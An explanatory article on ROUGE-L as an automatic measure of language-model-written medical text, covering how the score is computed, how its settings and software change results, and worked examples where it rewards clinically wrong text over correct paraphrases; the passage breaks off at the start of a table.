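# ROUGE-L as a Measure of Generated Medical Text, and How Well It Tracks Clinical Correctness

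## Scoring medical text against a reference: the basic ideas

ROUGE-L is an automatic measure of how closely a machine-written text matches one that a person wrote for the same purpose. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest common subsequence of the two texts, which is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Chin-Yew Lin published it in 2004 as part of ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a software package for evaluating automatic summaries, which at the time were mostly summaries of news articles. Researchers now report ROUGE-L for medical text written by language models, such as answers to health questions, consultation notes, discharge summaries (the account of a hospital stay that goes to the next doctor) and radiology reports.

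All of these are free text, which is hard to mark because, unlike a multiple-choice examination, it has no answer key. Five doctors who summarise the same admission will write five different discharge summaries, and several may be equally good.

Reference-based evaluation uses a human-written text, the reference, as the answer key. For example, a researcher might have a model summarize a patient's record, then compute how similar the result is to the summary the ward doctor wrote from the same record. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by what they compare. ROUGE-L is one of the measures of lexical overlap, which count shared words regardless of meaning. Others, such as BERTScore, compare the vectors a language model uses to represent each word, so different words with similar meanings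 can count as a partial match.

Using similarity to a reference as a measure of quality assumes that the reference is good and that other good texts resemble it. The second condition is harder to meet in medical language. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) treats "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion" as clinically equivalent. The first phrase describes a sign on a chest X-ray and the second its usual cause, a little fluid around the lung. The phrases share no words, so an overlap score gives no credit for the match. The seven models in that paper had ROUGE-L scores between 0.04 and 0.17 on full reports. A reader cannot tell from these scores alone how much of the shortfall was due to bad radiology and how much to different wording.

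### What clinicians rate, and what it costs

The alternative to scoring against a reference is to ask clinicians to judge the text, and their answers depend on which quality they are asked about. Correctness is whether the medical statements are true and fit the patient or the question. Completeness is whether anything the reader needs is missing. Usefulness is whether the text does its job for its reader, and safety is whether acting on it could hurt someone. A discharge summary that leaves out a newly started blood thinner can be correct in every sentence and still be incomplete and dangerous. A four-page summary with no errors or omissions may be useless to a family doctor who has two minutes to read it.

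Published rating schemes use more detailed criteria, and Croxford and colleagues found seven that recur. The two that matter most here are hallucination, meaning content that does not follow from the source, and omission, meaning leaving out a fact that a medical professional would have included. The others are the amount of revision a text needs, its faithfulness to the source (including how confident the source was), bias or harm, the quality of the evidence behind it, and fluency. Some schemes use yes-or-no questions, some use scales of three to nine points, some count errors, and some measure how much a clinician has to edit before the text is acceptable.

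A real text can do well on some of these qualities and badly on others. At the university hospital in Lausanne, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, had two clinicians rate discharge notes that six small open models had rewritten for patients. The clinicians were neutral to satisfied about completeness, safety and the accuracy of the diagnoses. They rated the treatment plans and patient instructions below neutral, and they were very dissatisfied with the tone. An automatic score combines all of this into one number, which, as Croxford and colleagues point out, makes it hard to find what is wrong with a text.

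Ratings like these are slow and expensive. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, human evaluators took an average of 600 seconds to rate one summary of a patient's records, while a large language model took 22 seconds. Clinicians, whose workload the software is supposed to reduce, also need training on the rating scheme.

A scoping review of 30 clinical summarisation studies published between 2020 and mid-2024 found that 10 relied on automatic scores alone (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*). The other 20 used human raters, but generally on few texts. Of the 18 that stated a number, 10 had people read between 2 and 50 documents, and only two went above 100. About a dozen studies ran their automatic scores on more than a thousand documents. Twelve studies had raters judge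 factual correctness, and twelve had them judge whether the summary held the information it should. Only three looked at usefulness in the clinic, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

Xu and colleagues ran into the same shortage in another part of their study and responded in a typical way. They had six models each summarise 40 discharge letters in about 300 words. At ten minutes per summary, one clinician would need 40 hours to rate all 240. The team judged this "infeasible", having already used clinicians to assess translations, patient notes and diagnostic suggestions, and used a ROUGE score instead. They chose a close relative of ROUGE-L that counts shared runs of consecutive words, and deducted points from summaries that were too long. After the deduction, the best model scored 0.169 and the worst 0.107. The deduction also changed the ranking, moving the model with the highest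 original score, 0.287, to third place.

The summaries may well have been poor, as the team inferred from the low scores, but no clinician rated those 240 texts, so the study doesn't show what level of clinical quality a score of 0.169 represents. The team also tried ROUGE on the diagnostic suggestions but dropped it because the doctors' reference notes were terse and full of local abbreviations and shared few words with the models' prose.

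### Why medicine took over a news-summary score

Cost explains much of it. ROUGE-L needs no clinician at the moment of scoring, and a laptop can compute it for thousands of texts.

Hospital archives also supply ready-made references. Half of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed used MIMIC, a public collection of records from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital, and 17 worked on radiology reports. Most of those 17 had the model write the "impression", the short conclusion at the end of a report, from the findings above it. Every archived report already contains a radiologist's impression, which serves as the reference. The method works less well where no such text exists. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* had no ideal summaries to compare with, so it compared its summaries with the full patient record, which lowers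 any overlap score simply because a summary is shorter than its source.

The other reason for using ROUGE is convention. Twenty-four of Bednarczyk's 30 studies reported a ROUGE score, three times as many as reported the next most common measure. Croxford and colleagues call ROUGE-L the current gold standard among automatic measures for summaries, though their review is otherwise critical of it. In the later published version, *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, one of the grounds for including a paper was that it showed an improvement over ROUGE. New measures have to beat ROUGE, so papers that propose them keep reporting it.

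Papers on medical text were still using ROUGE-L in 2026. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* reported ROUGE-L against physicians' own summaries as one of eight automatic measures, alongside a physician review. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation* used it to compare three models, which averaged 0.84, 0.68 and 0.20. *Tuning and clinical application of large language models in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a review, found that 10 studies (37%) used ROUGE and 21 (78%) used human raters, so in that field ROUGE is more of a supplement to human rating.

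How to interpret ROUGE-L scores is less settled. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* reported a score of 0.24 and took it to mean that about a quarter of the words matched the reference. *KeyCap3D*, on captions for medical images, called its score of 0.51 on 20 test samples strong performance because it was above 0.5. Neither interpretation covers what the score means for patients. ROUGE-L scores have clinical meaning only once someone has compared them with clinicians' judgments of the same texts.

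### Testing the score against clinicians

To test how well ROUGE-L tracks clinical correctness, clinicians rate a set of generated texts, a program computes ROUGE-L for each, and a correlation coefficient measures how strongly the ratings and scores are associated. Three coefficients are in common use, and all range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association of the kind the coefficient measures. The invented example below has five answers to a medical question.

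| Answer | Clinician's rating (1–5) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.30 |
| B | 4 | 0.20 |
| C | 3 | 0.34 |
| D | 2 | 0.18 |
| E | 1 | 0.26 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line describes the relation between the two columns. Here it is 0.24. Its square, about 6%, is the share of the variance in one column that the line accounts for. A coefficient of 0.2, typical of a weak metric, accounts for 4%. Predicting clinicians' ratings from such a metric, instead of guessing the average rating every time, reduces the typical error by about 2%.

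Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks, so it measures how consistently one variable rises with the other, regardless of the size of the gaps between values. In the example it is 0.30. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), where NLG stands for natural language generation, illustrates the difference with a curved relation that always rises, for which Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is lower.

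Kendall's coefficient takes every possible pair of texts, counts the pairs that both columns put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. The five answers make ten pairs. ROUGE-L and the clinician order six of them the same way and four the opposite way, so Kendall's value is 0.2. For example, ROUGE-L puts the worst answer, E, above B, which the clinician thought good. A value of 0.2 is weak. Ignoring ties, it means that two texts come out in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many texts get the same mark on a five-point scale, so researchers generally use a version of the formula that adjusts for ties.

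Kendall values are usually smaller than Pearson values on the same data, so a Kendall value in one paper should not be compared directly with a Pearson value in another. For normally distributed data, a Pearson value of 0.2 corresponds to a Kendall value of about 0.13, which means 56% of pairs are in the right order. Statistical significance doesn't measure the strength of a correlation, because with a few thousand texts, even a correlation too weak to be useful will be significant.

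Clinicians also disagree with one another, which limits how well any score can match their ratings. The usual measure of their agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or chance. An ICC of 1 means full agreement. The stricter form also falls when one rater always scores a point lower than another, which Pearson's coefficient does not detect. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports a high ICC of 0.818 between its language model and expert human raters. If the experts' own ICC is low, a low correlation between ROUGE-L and their ratings may be partly due to inconsistency in the ratings.

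Only four of the studies in Bednarczyk's review reported how well their raters agreed, so readers often cannot check. Xu and colleagues did report agreement, using a different coefficient that corrects for chance. Their clinicians agreed fairly well about the accuracy and safety of diagnostic suggestions. The coefficient for the safety of patient notes was low for several models and sometimes below zero, though the clinicians often gave the same marks. This can happen when nearly every text gets the same mark, which is common for safety.

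The score can be correlated with the ratings at the item level or the system level. Item-level correlation compares them across individual texts, which tests whether a higher score indicates a better text. System-level correlation first averages the score and the ratings over all the texts each model wrote, then compares those averages across models.

Whether correlation with human ratings is measured at system level or item level can completely change the verdict on a metric. System-level correlations tend to be higher, partly because averaging removes the noise in single texts. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used 30 sets of human ratings from outside medicine, covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. Averaged over these sets, ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings was 0.53 at system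 level and −0.03 at item level, where it was computed separately within each system. On this evidence, ROUGE-L helped somewhat in telling good systems from bad ones but didn't help identify the better outputs of a single system.

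## Computing the score

To compute ROUGE-L, a program splits the reference and the generated text into words, finds the length of their longest common subsequence (LCS), and compares that length with the lengths of the two texts. In the example used here, the reference is the patient instruction "take one tablet twice a day" (6 words). The generated text is "take two tablets twice daily" (5 words), which doubles the dose.

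### Finding the longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting any number of words and keeping the rest in order. "Take twice day" is a subsequence of the reference. Checking whether each subsequence of the reference appears in the generated text is impractical because the number of subsequences doubles with every added word. A 100-word reference has about 10³⁰ of them.

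The standard method, called dynamic programming, solves the problem for the beginnings of the two texts first and builds up from there. The program makes a table with a row for each reference word and a column for each generated word. Each cell holds the LCS length of the two texts up to that point. For example, the cell in row "twice" and column "tablets" compares "take one tablet twice" with "take two tablets". The program starts with an extra row and column of zeros, because an empty text has no words in common with anything, and then fills in the cells from the top left by two rules:

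- If the row's word and the column's word are the same, the cell is one more than the cell diagonally above and to the left.
- If they differ, the cell is the larger of the cell above and the cell to the left.

The second rule works because two different words cannot both be the last word of the common subsequence. At least one of them is unused, so the program can drop it without shortening the subsequence.

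| | (empty) | take | two | tablets | twice | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| take | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tablet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| day | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell is the LCS length for the complete texts, so L = 2. To recover the words, the program walks back from that cell towards the top left. It moves up or left as long as the number stays the same, and when it can't, it records a match and moves diagonally. Here it finds "twice" and then "take". The work grows with the product of the two lengths, but a computer handles both the 30 cells here and the 250,000 for two 500-word discharge summaries almost instantly.

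Some descriptions of ROUGE-L, including some in the medical literature, wrongly require the matched words to be consecutive. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues, 2025) defines the LCS as the "longest consecutive matching words", then contradicts this by adding that other words may interrupt the sequence. The longest run of consecutive shared words is the longest common substring, a different quantity. In the tablet example, it is one word long, while the LCS is two words long.

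ROUGE-L does not penalize gaps between matching words, but the words must appear in the same order. Lin, in *ROUGE*, illustrates this with the reference "police killed the gunman". The LCS with "police kill the gunman" is three words long, for a score of 0.75, while the LCS with "the gunman kill police" is two words ("the gunman"), for a score of 0.5. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word phrases, gives both sentences the same score because each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. One weakness of ROUGE-L is that it counts only a single subsequence. "The gunman police killed" contains both "the gunman" and "police killed", but the LCS can include only one of these pairs, so the sentence also scores 0.5.

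Two variants in Lin's package treat these cases differently. ROUGE-W gives extra credit when matched words are consecutive. ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that appear in the same order in both texts, whatever the gap between them.

### From the length to a score

With L the length of the LCS, m the number of words in the reference and n the number in the generated text, Lin defines

Recall: R = L / m

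Precision: P = L / n

F-measure: F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The weight β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. When β is 0, F equals precision, and as β grows, F approaches recall. Most people who report an F-measure use β = 1, which weights the two equally. Substituting L/m and L/n then gives a much simpler formula:

F = 2L / (m + n)

The F score is twice the number of matched words divided by the total number of words in both texts. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. In the tablet example, recall is 2/6 = 0.33, precision is 2/5 = 0.40 and F is 4/11 = 0.36.

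In the paper on discharge summaries, a score of 0.24 is interpreted to mean that about a quarter of the words matched the reference. That is correct only if the generated summaries were about as long as the references. If a generated summary is three times as long as its reference, an F-measure of 0.24 means that 48% of the reference's words and 16% of the generated words matched. The two texts may also share more words than the score counts, because ROUGE-L only counts matches that occur in the same order in both.

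Lin's own evaluations set β so high that only recall counted, instead of using the balanced F-measure. They used data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization evaluations sponsored by the US standards agency NIST. Using only recall was reasonable there because the organisers fixed the length of the summaries, at 100 words for example, so a system could not gain much by writing more. Without a length limit, a generated text that contains the whole reference has a recall of 1, however much other text it includes.

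Some medical papers also use recall alone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) defines ROUGE-L as the LCS length divided by the length of the reference. In that study, GPT-4 turned clinical case descriptions into simulated consultations and then summarized them, with the original descriptions as references. The mean ROUGE-L over 100 summaries was 0.250.

The originals ranged from 2.9 times as long as their summaries to less than a third as long. A recall of 0.25 corresponds to an F-measure of 0.37 at the first extreme and 0.12 at the second. On average the summaries were about as long as the originals, so the mean F-measure was probably not far from 0.25. But the reported 0.25 is a recall, so it is not directly comparable with an F-measure from another paper.

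### Several sentences and several references

Most medical texts are longer than one sentence, and there are two ways to extend the calculation to them. The simpler one treats each text as a single sequence of words. The other, Lin's summary-level version, finds the LCS of each reference sentence with every sentence of the generated text and marks the reference words that appear in at least one LCS. The marked words in a reference sentence are its union LCS. The total number of marked words across all reference sentences replaces L.

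In Lin's example, the reference sentence is w1 w2 w3 w4 w5, where each symbol stands for a word. The generated text has two sentences, w1 w2 w6 w7 w8 and w1 w3 w8 w9 w5. The LCS with the first is w1 w2, and with the second it is w1 w3 w5. Together they cover four of the five reference words (w1, w2, w3 and w5), so recall is 4/5. Precision is 4/10, and F is 0.53.

Treating this generated text as one sequence would also give L = 4. If the two generated sentences swap places, however, the longest common subsequence in the undivided text is only three words (w1 w3 w5) and F drops to 0.40, while the summary-level score stays at 0.53. The summary-level version therefore accounts for word order within sentences but not for sentence order.

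Comparing passages separately can make a large difference for clinical documents, which have sections. Suppose a reference has 50 words on the hospital stay followed by 50 on medication, and a model writes the same two passages in the opposite order. If the program compares the full texts, the LCS can match only one passage, so F is about 0.5. If it compares the passages separately, F is 1.

Lin's published summary-level formula can also count the same generated words more than once. If "the patient" occurs in two reference sentences and the generated text is just "the patient", the formula counts both words twice and gives a precision of 2. A program has to cap the count to keep the score from exceeding 1. It also needs a rule for ties, since two texts can have several longest common subsequences. Suppose the reference is "stop aspirin start warfarin" and the generated sentences are "start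 warfarin stop aspirin" and "stop aspirin today". The first generated sentence has two possible matches of equal length, "start warfarin" and "stop aspirin". When combined with the second sentence's match, "stop aspirin", the first option covers all four reference words and the second covers only two.

When there are several references, Lin scores the generated text against each and takes the highest score. Lin's software also uses jackknifing, which leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score against the remaining ones, and averages the results. This allows a fair comparison with people. A human summary that serves as one of four references can only be scored against the other three, so the software scores systems against three at a time as well.

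Lin and Och's *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence*, also from 2004, uses a slightly different formula. It combines the highest recall and the highest precision into one F-measure, even if they come from different references. A widely available Python implementation, documented in Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, instead lets the user choose between the best F-measure and the average over all references.

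The method of combining multiple references can change the score substantially. For example, a generated text of 10 words might have two references, one with 4 words, of which 3 match, and one with 12 words, of which 6 match. The F-measures are 0.43 and 0.55. Taking the best gives 0.55, averaging gives 0.49, and the formula in Lin and Och gives 0.67. Jackknifing also gives 0.49, because with only two references it is the same as averaging.

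### Settings that change the number

Before computing L, the program splits the text into words and applies a rule for when two words match. In the table above, "tablet" and "tablets" did not match. A stemmer, which strips word endings by rule, reduces both to "tablet". Lin and Och used the Porter stemmer to make matching more lenient. With stemming, the tablet row gains a match, L rises to 3, and F becomes 6/11 = 0.55. The stemmer does not match "daily" with "day".

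Another option is to remove very common words, called stopwords, before matching. Removing only "a" from the reference shortens it to five words. The next table gives the scores for the tablet example under four combinations of these settings.

| Setting | L | Recall | Precision | F (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words as written | 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Stemming | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
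| "a" removed | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stemming, "a" removed | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

All twelve scores are for the same instruction with the same doubled dose. The highest is nearly twice the lowest, and a paper could report any of them as ROUGE-L. A setting that raises every system's score by a similar amount has little effect on rankings, and Lin found that stemming made no difference to ROUGE's agreement with human judges on summaries of single news articles. But the setting matters to anyone who interprets the score itself or compares it with a score from elsewhere.

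Splitting the text into words, or tokenisation, causes problems in medicine because so much of the meaning is in numbers and symbols. By default, the Lightning AI implementation replaces every character that is not a letter or digit with a space, then splits at the spaces, so "0.5 mg" becomes three words: "0", "5" and "mg". If the reference is "0.5 mg" and the generated text is "5 mg", a tenfold overdose, two words match and F is 0.8. Splitting only at the original spaces would leave one match, "mg", and give 0.5. The default rule also removes plus and minus signs, so "HIV+" and "HIV-" become the same word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so researchers scoring Chinese medical text must either treat each character as a word or run a separate program to find the words.

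Sentence splitting is another setting, and it determines which of the two multi-sentence versions of ROUGE-L a paper reports. Google's Python package *rouge-score* has both. Its rougeL ignores line breaks, while rougeLsum treats each line break as the end of a sentence and computes the union LCS.

If the texts contain no line breaks, rougeLsum treats each one as a single sentence and gives the same result as rougeL, unless the user turns on an option that splits the text into sentences. Text copied from hospital systems may have line breaks in the middle of sentences, which rougeLsum treats as sentence boundaries. According to the package's documentation, rougeLsum is the version that *Get To The Point*, a paper on summarization, reports as ROUGE-L. A medical paper that reports only "ROUGE-L" may therefore mean either version.

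### Software and reproducibility

Lin's original program is written in Perl, but many researchers now use Python versions. Some are independent rewrites, and others are wrappers around another package. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, provides a ROUGE function that calls Google's package. Google's package leaves out the original's stopword removal setting because its developers could not replicate it exactly and the original's stopword list has no clear licence for redistribution.

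*A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries* (Hong, Conroy and colleagues, 2014) shows how much evaluation settings can change a ROUGE score. Because their settings differed, three papers reported ROUGE-1 recall of 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8% for the same system, the best in the 2004 DUC evaluation. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary, in any order.

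Hong and colleagues then scored this system and eleven others with the same settings. ROUGE-1 recall ranged only from 35.3% for the weakest baseline to 39.8% for the best system. So the settings had changed one system's published score by about 8 points, while ten years of work on summarization had raised scores by less than 5 points when measured consistently. These figures are for ROUGE-1, but ROUGE-L depends on most of the same settings, and also on how sentences are handled.

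Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that they routinely omit the settings, so others cannot reproduce most of the scores. It also found that many papers use unofficial packages with programming errors that produce wrong scores.

Hong and colleagues report their ROUGE settings in a single footnote. It gives the version of the program (1.5.5) and all the options they ran it with, which set the stemming, the 100-word cut-off, the treatment of several references and the weight between recall and precision. For a medical paper that reports ROUGE-L today, the equivalent is the name and version of the package, whether the score is recall or F, whether it is rougeL or rougeLsum, and how the program stemmed and split the text. If a paper leaves these out, readers can compare its ROUGE-L scores with one another, provided the same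 program scored every system, but not with scores from other papers.

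## What the score rewards and what it penalises

Most of ROUGE-L's behaviour on medical text follows from the formula F = 2L/(m + n), in which every matched word counts the same. If a 100-word text has one wrong word and otherwise matches a 100-word reference, L is 99 instead of 100 and F is 0.99 instead of 1, whether the wrong word is "the" or the name of the drug.

Suppose the reference is "do not take ibuprofen if you have kidney disease" (9 words). The output "do take ibuprofen if you have kidney disease" leaves out one word and reverses the advice. All eight of its words match in order, so F = 16/17 = 0.94. The output "people with renal impairment should avoid ibuprofen" gives the right advice, but only one of its seven words matches, so F = 2/16 = 0.125.

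If a text and its reference are both m words long and differ in k words, the text's ROUGE-L score is 1 − k/m. A correct paraphrase that changes two words therefore scores lower than a text of the same length that changes one word and gets the meaning wrong.

### Common words and rare words

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, tested the equal weighting on images that each had five human-written captions. They treated one caption per image as a system's output, scored it against the other four, and got a ROUGE-L of 47.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Replacing every "people" in the treated captions with a placeholder lowered the score to 47.0, and so did changing every "woman" to "man". Replacing every "a" lowered it to 34.8.

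This is partly because "a" is so frequent, at 16.7% of all words compared with 0.6% for "people". But when the researchers replaced the same share of words with randomly chosen content words as the targets, the score fell by only 5.7 points, to 41.7, compared with 12.6 points for losing the articles. The likely reason is that almost every caption contains an "a", while two people describing the same picture often choose different nouns. So although the formula weights all words equally, common words contribute more of the matches, and in a clinical note those are words like "the", "of" and "with".

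### Medical cases

The table below gives nine invented examples, each with a reference, a medically incorrect text and a medically correct one. The scores use unstemmed words.

| Case | Reference | Wrong text | F | Correct text | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | patient denies chest pain on exertion | patient reports chest pain on exertion | 0.83 | no chest pain when exercising | 0.36 |
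| Dose | start metoprolol 25 mg twice daily | start metoprolol 250 mg twice daily | 0.83 | begin 25 mg metoprolol every 12 hours | 0.31 |
| Unit | levothyroxine 50 micrograms once daily | levothyroxine 50 milligrams once daily | 0.80 | 50 mcg levothyroxine every morning | 0.20 |
| Side | arthroscopy of the left knee | arthroscopy of the right knee | 0.80 | left knee arthroscopy | 0.50 |
| Synonyms | history of myocardial infarction and hypertension | history of pulmonary embolism and hypotension | 0.50 | previous heart attack and high blood pressure | 0.15 |
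| Added advice | drink plenty of fluids and rest | drink plenty of fluids and exercise | 0.83 | drink plenty of fluids and rest and call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days | 0.50 |
| Hedging | the rash is probably viral | the rash is viral | 0.89 | a virus is the likely cause of the rash | 0.29 |
| Stock phrases | stop warfarin before surgery and contact your doctor if you have any questions | take antibiotics with food and contact your doctor if you have any questions | 0.69 | stop warfarin before surgery | 0.47 |
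| Order | take ibuprofen and avoid aspirin | take aspirin and avoid ibuprofen | 0.60 | avoid aspirin and take ibuprofen | 0.40 |

The wrong text scores higher in every row. These examples show only that this can happen, since a correct text that kept the reference's wording would score close to 1.

Clinicians express negation in many ways, including "denies", "no", "without" and "negative for", each one or two words long. Leaving out a negation lowers the score even less than replacing it, because the generated text also gets shorter. In a 100-word text, a replaced word lowers the score by 0.01 and a missing word by about 0.005.

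A number is usually one word, so writing 250 mg of metoprolol, a heart drug, instead of 25 mg lowers the score as much as writing 26 mg. The mistake in the unit example also changes only one word, but it would give the patient a thousand times the right amount of a thyroid hormone.

The correct text in the synonyms row shares only the word "and" with its reference. The abbreviated version a doctor might write, "hx of MI and HTN", scores 0.36, entirely from "of" and "and". Stemming doesn't help because "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" share no stem.

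In the row on added advice, the correct text contains the whole reference plus advice on when to call a doctor. It is three times as long as the reference, so it scores 0.50. A clinician might well prefer it to the reference.

Hedging words such as "probably" and "possible" show the next doctor how sure the writer was. Leaving one out of a short sentence lowers the ROUGE-L score by about a tenth, but in a full-length note the drop is too small to notice.

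A text can get a high score from stock phrases even if it contains nothing correct about the patient. In an extreme case from video captioning, Caglayan and colleagues used the caption "A man is playing" for all 670 test videos and got a ROUGE-L of 59.7, compared with 71.5 for the best captioning system.

In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai, Dixit and colleagues wrote 34 templates that each change a text in one specific way, for example by negating it, changing a number or substituting a synonym, and asked people to rate the results. For several templates, changes in the automatic scores did not agree with changes in the human ratings. In radiology, *ReEvalMed* (2025) reports that ROUGE-L penalizes harmless rewording and is poor at detecting significant errors. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) found that reversing a negation in a spine MRI report lowers standard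 metric scores less than harmless restructuring does.

### Word order

Swapping the two halves of a sentence, or two sections of a note, cuts F from 1 to about 0.5. Doctors and models often reorder clauses without changing the meaning, as in "if you feel dizzy, lie down" and "lie down if you feel dizzy". In the last row of the table, the correct text only reorders the clauses and scores 0.40. The wrong text swaps the two drug names, which reverses both pieces of advice, but scores 0.60.

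Repeating a reordered text can raise its score. If a model writes "avoid aspirin and take ibuprofen" twice, the common subsequence can combine "take ibuprofen" from the first copy with "avoid aspirin" from the second. L doubles from 2 to 4 and F rises from 0.40 to 0.53. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of summary evaluation, notes that longer texts can inflate ROUGE scores by duplicating segments of the reference. To limit the effect of length, the study used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked models for 100 words.

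### Length

A text that contains the whole reference in order but is c times as long has L = m and n = cm, so F = 2/(1 + c). The score is 0.67 at twice the reference's length, 0.50 at three times and 0.33 at five times, even if every added word is true and useful. The same formula applies to a text that is 1/c as long as the reference and consists only of words from it in order. These are the highest scores possible at those lengths.

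*The Illusion of Progress* shows the effect of this ceiling on real answers. It used ROUGE-L to label answers to general-knowledge questions as right or wrong, as earlier work on detecting hallucinations had done, and counted a score below 0.3 as wrong. Under the formula, an answer can reach 0.3 only if it is at most about 5.7 times as long as the reference. A 100-word answer therefore needs a reference of at least 18 words, but the references in these question sets are often a name or a date. Answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were true.

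One of the study's questions is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model wrote "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", which scores 2/13 = 0.15 and counts as wrong. Another is how many episodes a television season had. The reference is "24 episodes", and the model's answer, "23 episodes", scores 0.5 and counts as right. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), penalizing correct but wordy answers is the most frequent error ROUGE makes in this setting.

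The study also shows how much an answer's format affects ROUGE-L. On questions taken from Google searches, ROUGE-L counted 7.8% of one model's answers as correct, while an LLM judge (a large language model that grades each answer) counted 39.0%. When the researchers gave the model five examples of short answers to imitate, the ROUGE-L figure rose to 20.9% and the LLM judge's fell slightly, to 35.8%. The model's large apparent improvement under ROUGE-L therefore came mostly from writing shorter answers.

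With longer references, longer texts often score higher instead, because adding words raises F if the share of added words that match is greater than F/2. For a text that scores 0.30, adding words raises the score if more than 15% of them match, and common words alone can often reach that share. The lower the score, the easier it is to raise by adding words. Eventually few words in the reference are left to match, and adding more lowers the score.

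Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found this pattern for ROUGE-1, whose F-measure has the same form but ignores word order. They had four systems summarize news articles at a range of lengths, up to 300 words for three of them and about 150 for the fourth, a neural model. The F-measure rose steeply with length, then declined, and no system gained from going beyond about 100 words. One system picked sentences at random, and its score rose from 0.245 at an average of 43 words to 0.296 at 85 with no change in method.

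*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) found a similar effect in headline writing. A baseline that copies the first words of the article scored 4.2 ROUGE-1 points higher when it copied about 18 words than when it copied the usual 8.

Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, measured how summary length affects 14 metrics, including ROUGE-L, on news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts. They held source and reference length constant and estimated how much the score changes when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length. ROUGE-L rose by 0.39 points out of 100 on news articles, 1.17 on how-to guides and 0.14 on Reddit posts.

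To check whether longer summaries score higher only because they are better, Guo and Vosoughi repeated the analysis with the summaries shuffled, so that each was scored against the reference for a different text. ROUGE-L still rose with length, by 0.18, 0.61 and 0.16 points per step. The summaries no longer matched their references, so this rise came from length alone. The steps are small, but on the shuffled how-to guides they add up to more than 5 points between the shortest and longest tenths of the summaries.

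Length has some value. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, people rated the opening sentences of news articles as summaries. The average rating for informativeness rose from 4.13 out of 7 for summaries of up to 50 words to 5.22 for summaries of up to 110. Guo and Vosoughi add that longer summaries may be more acceptable in medicine if they are more complete. A score that rises with length is therefore partly measuring content, but it is hard to tell how much.

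Sun and colleagues suggest dividing a system's score by that of a random sentence picker whose output has the same average length. This changed some rankings. A baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article had a higher ROUGE-1 score than one of the neural systems (0.401 against 0.392), but its summaries averaged 85 words and the neural system's 62. After the division, the neural system was ahead, 1.40 to 1.35. The headline study recommends a simpler remedy, which is to report average length and compare only systems whose outputs are about equally long. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that even two summarizers with very similar ROUGE-1 scores differed in length, with one writing summaries about 40% longer than the other's.

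### Errors that lower the score

ROUGE-L falls noticeably when a large part of the expected text is missing. If a generated text reproduces a share r of the reference and nothing else, F = 2r/(1 + r). Leaving out half the reference gives 0.67, and leaving out four fifths gives 0.33. A discharge summary that stops after the first paragraph or leaves out the medication section will usually score well below a complete one.

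The score also tends to be low for an answer on the wrong topic, since it shares few content words with the reference. It is rarely zero, because common words still match. "You should drink water if you have a headache" scores 0.33 against the ibuprofen reference because both contain "if you have". The correct paraphrase scores only 0.125, so a low score does not distinguish off-topic answers from correct paraphrases.

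Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, compared small and large errors in clinical notes. They took 40 reference notes from ACI-bench, a public collection of doctor-patient conversations with a note for each, planted one defect at a time, and scored each altered note against the original. The table gives the average drop in ROUGE-1 for some of the changes.

| Change to the note | Drop in ROUGE-1 |
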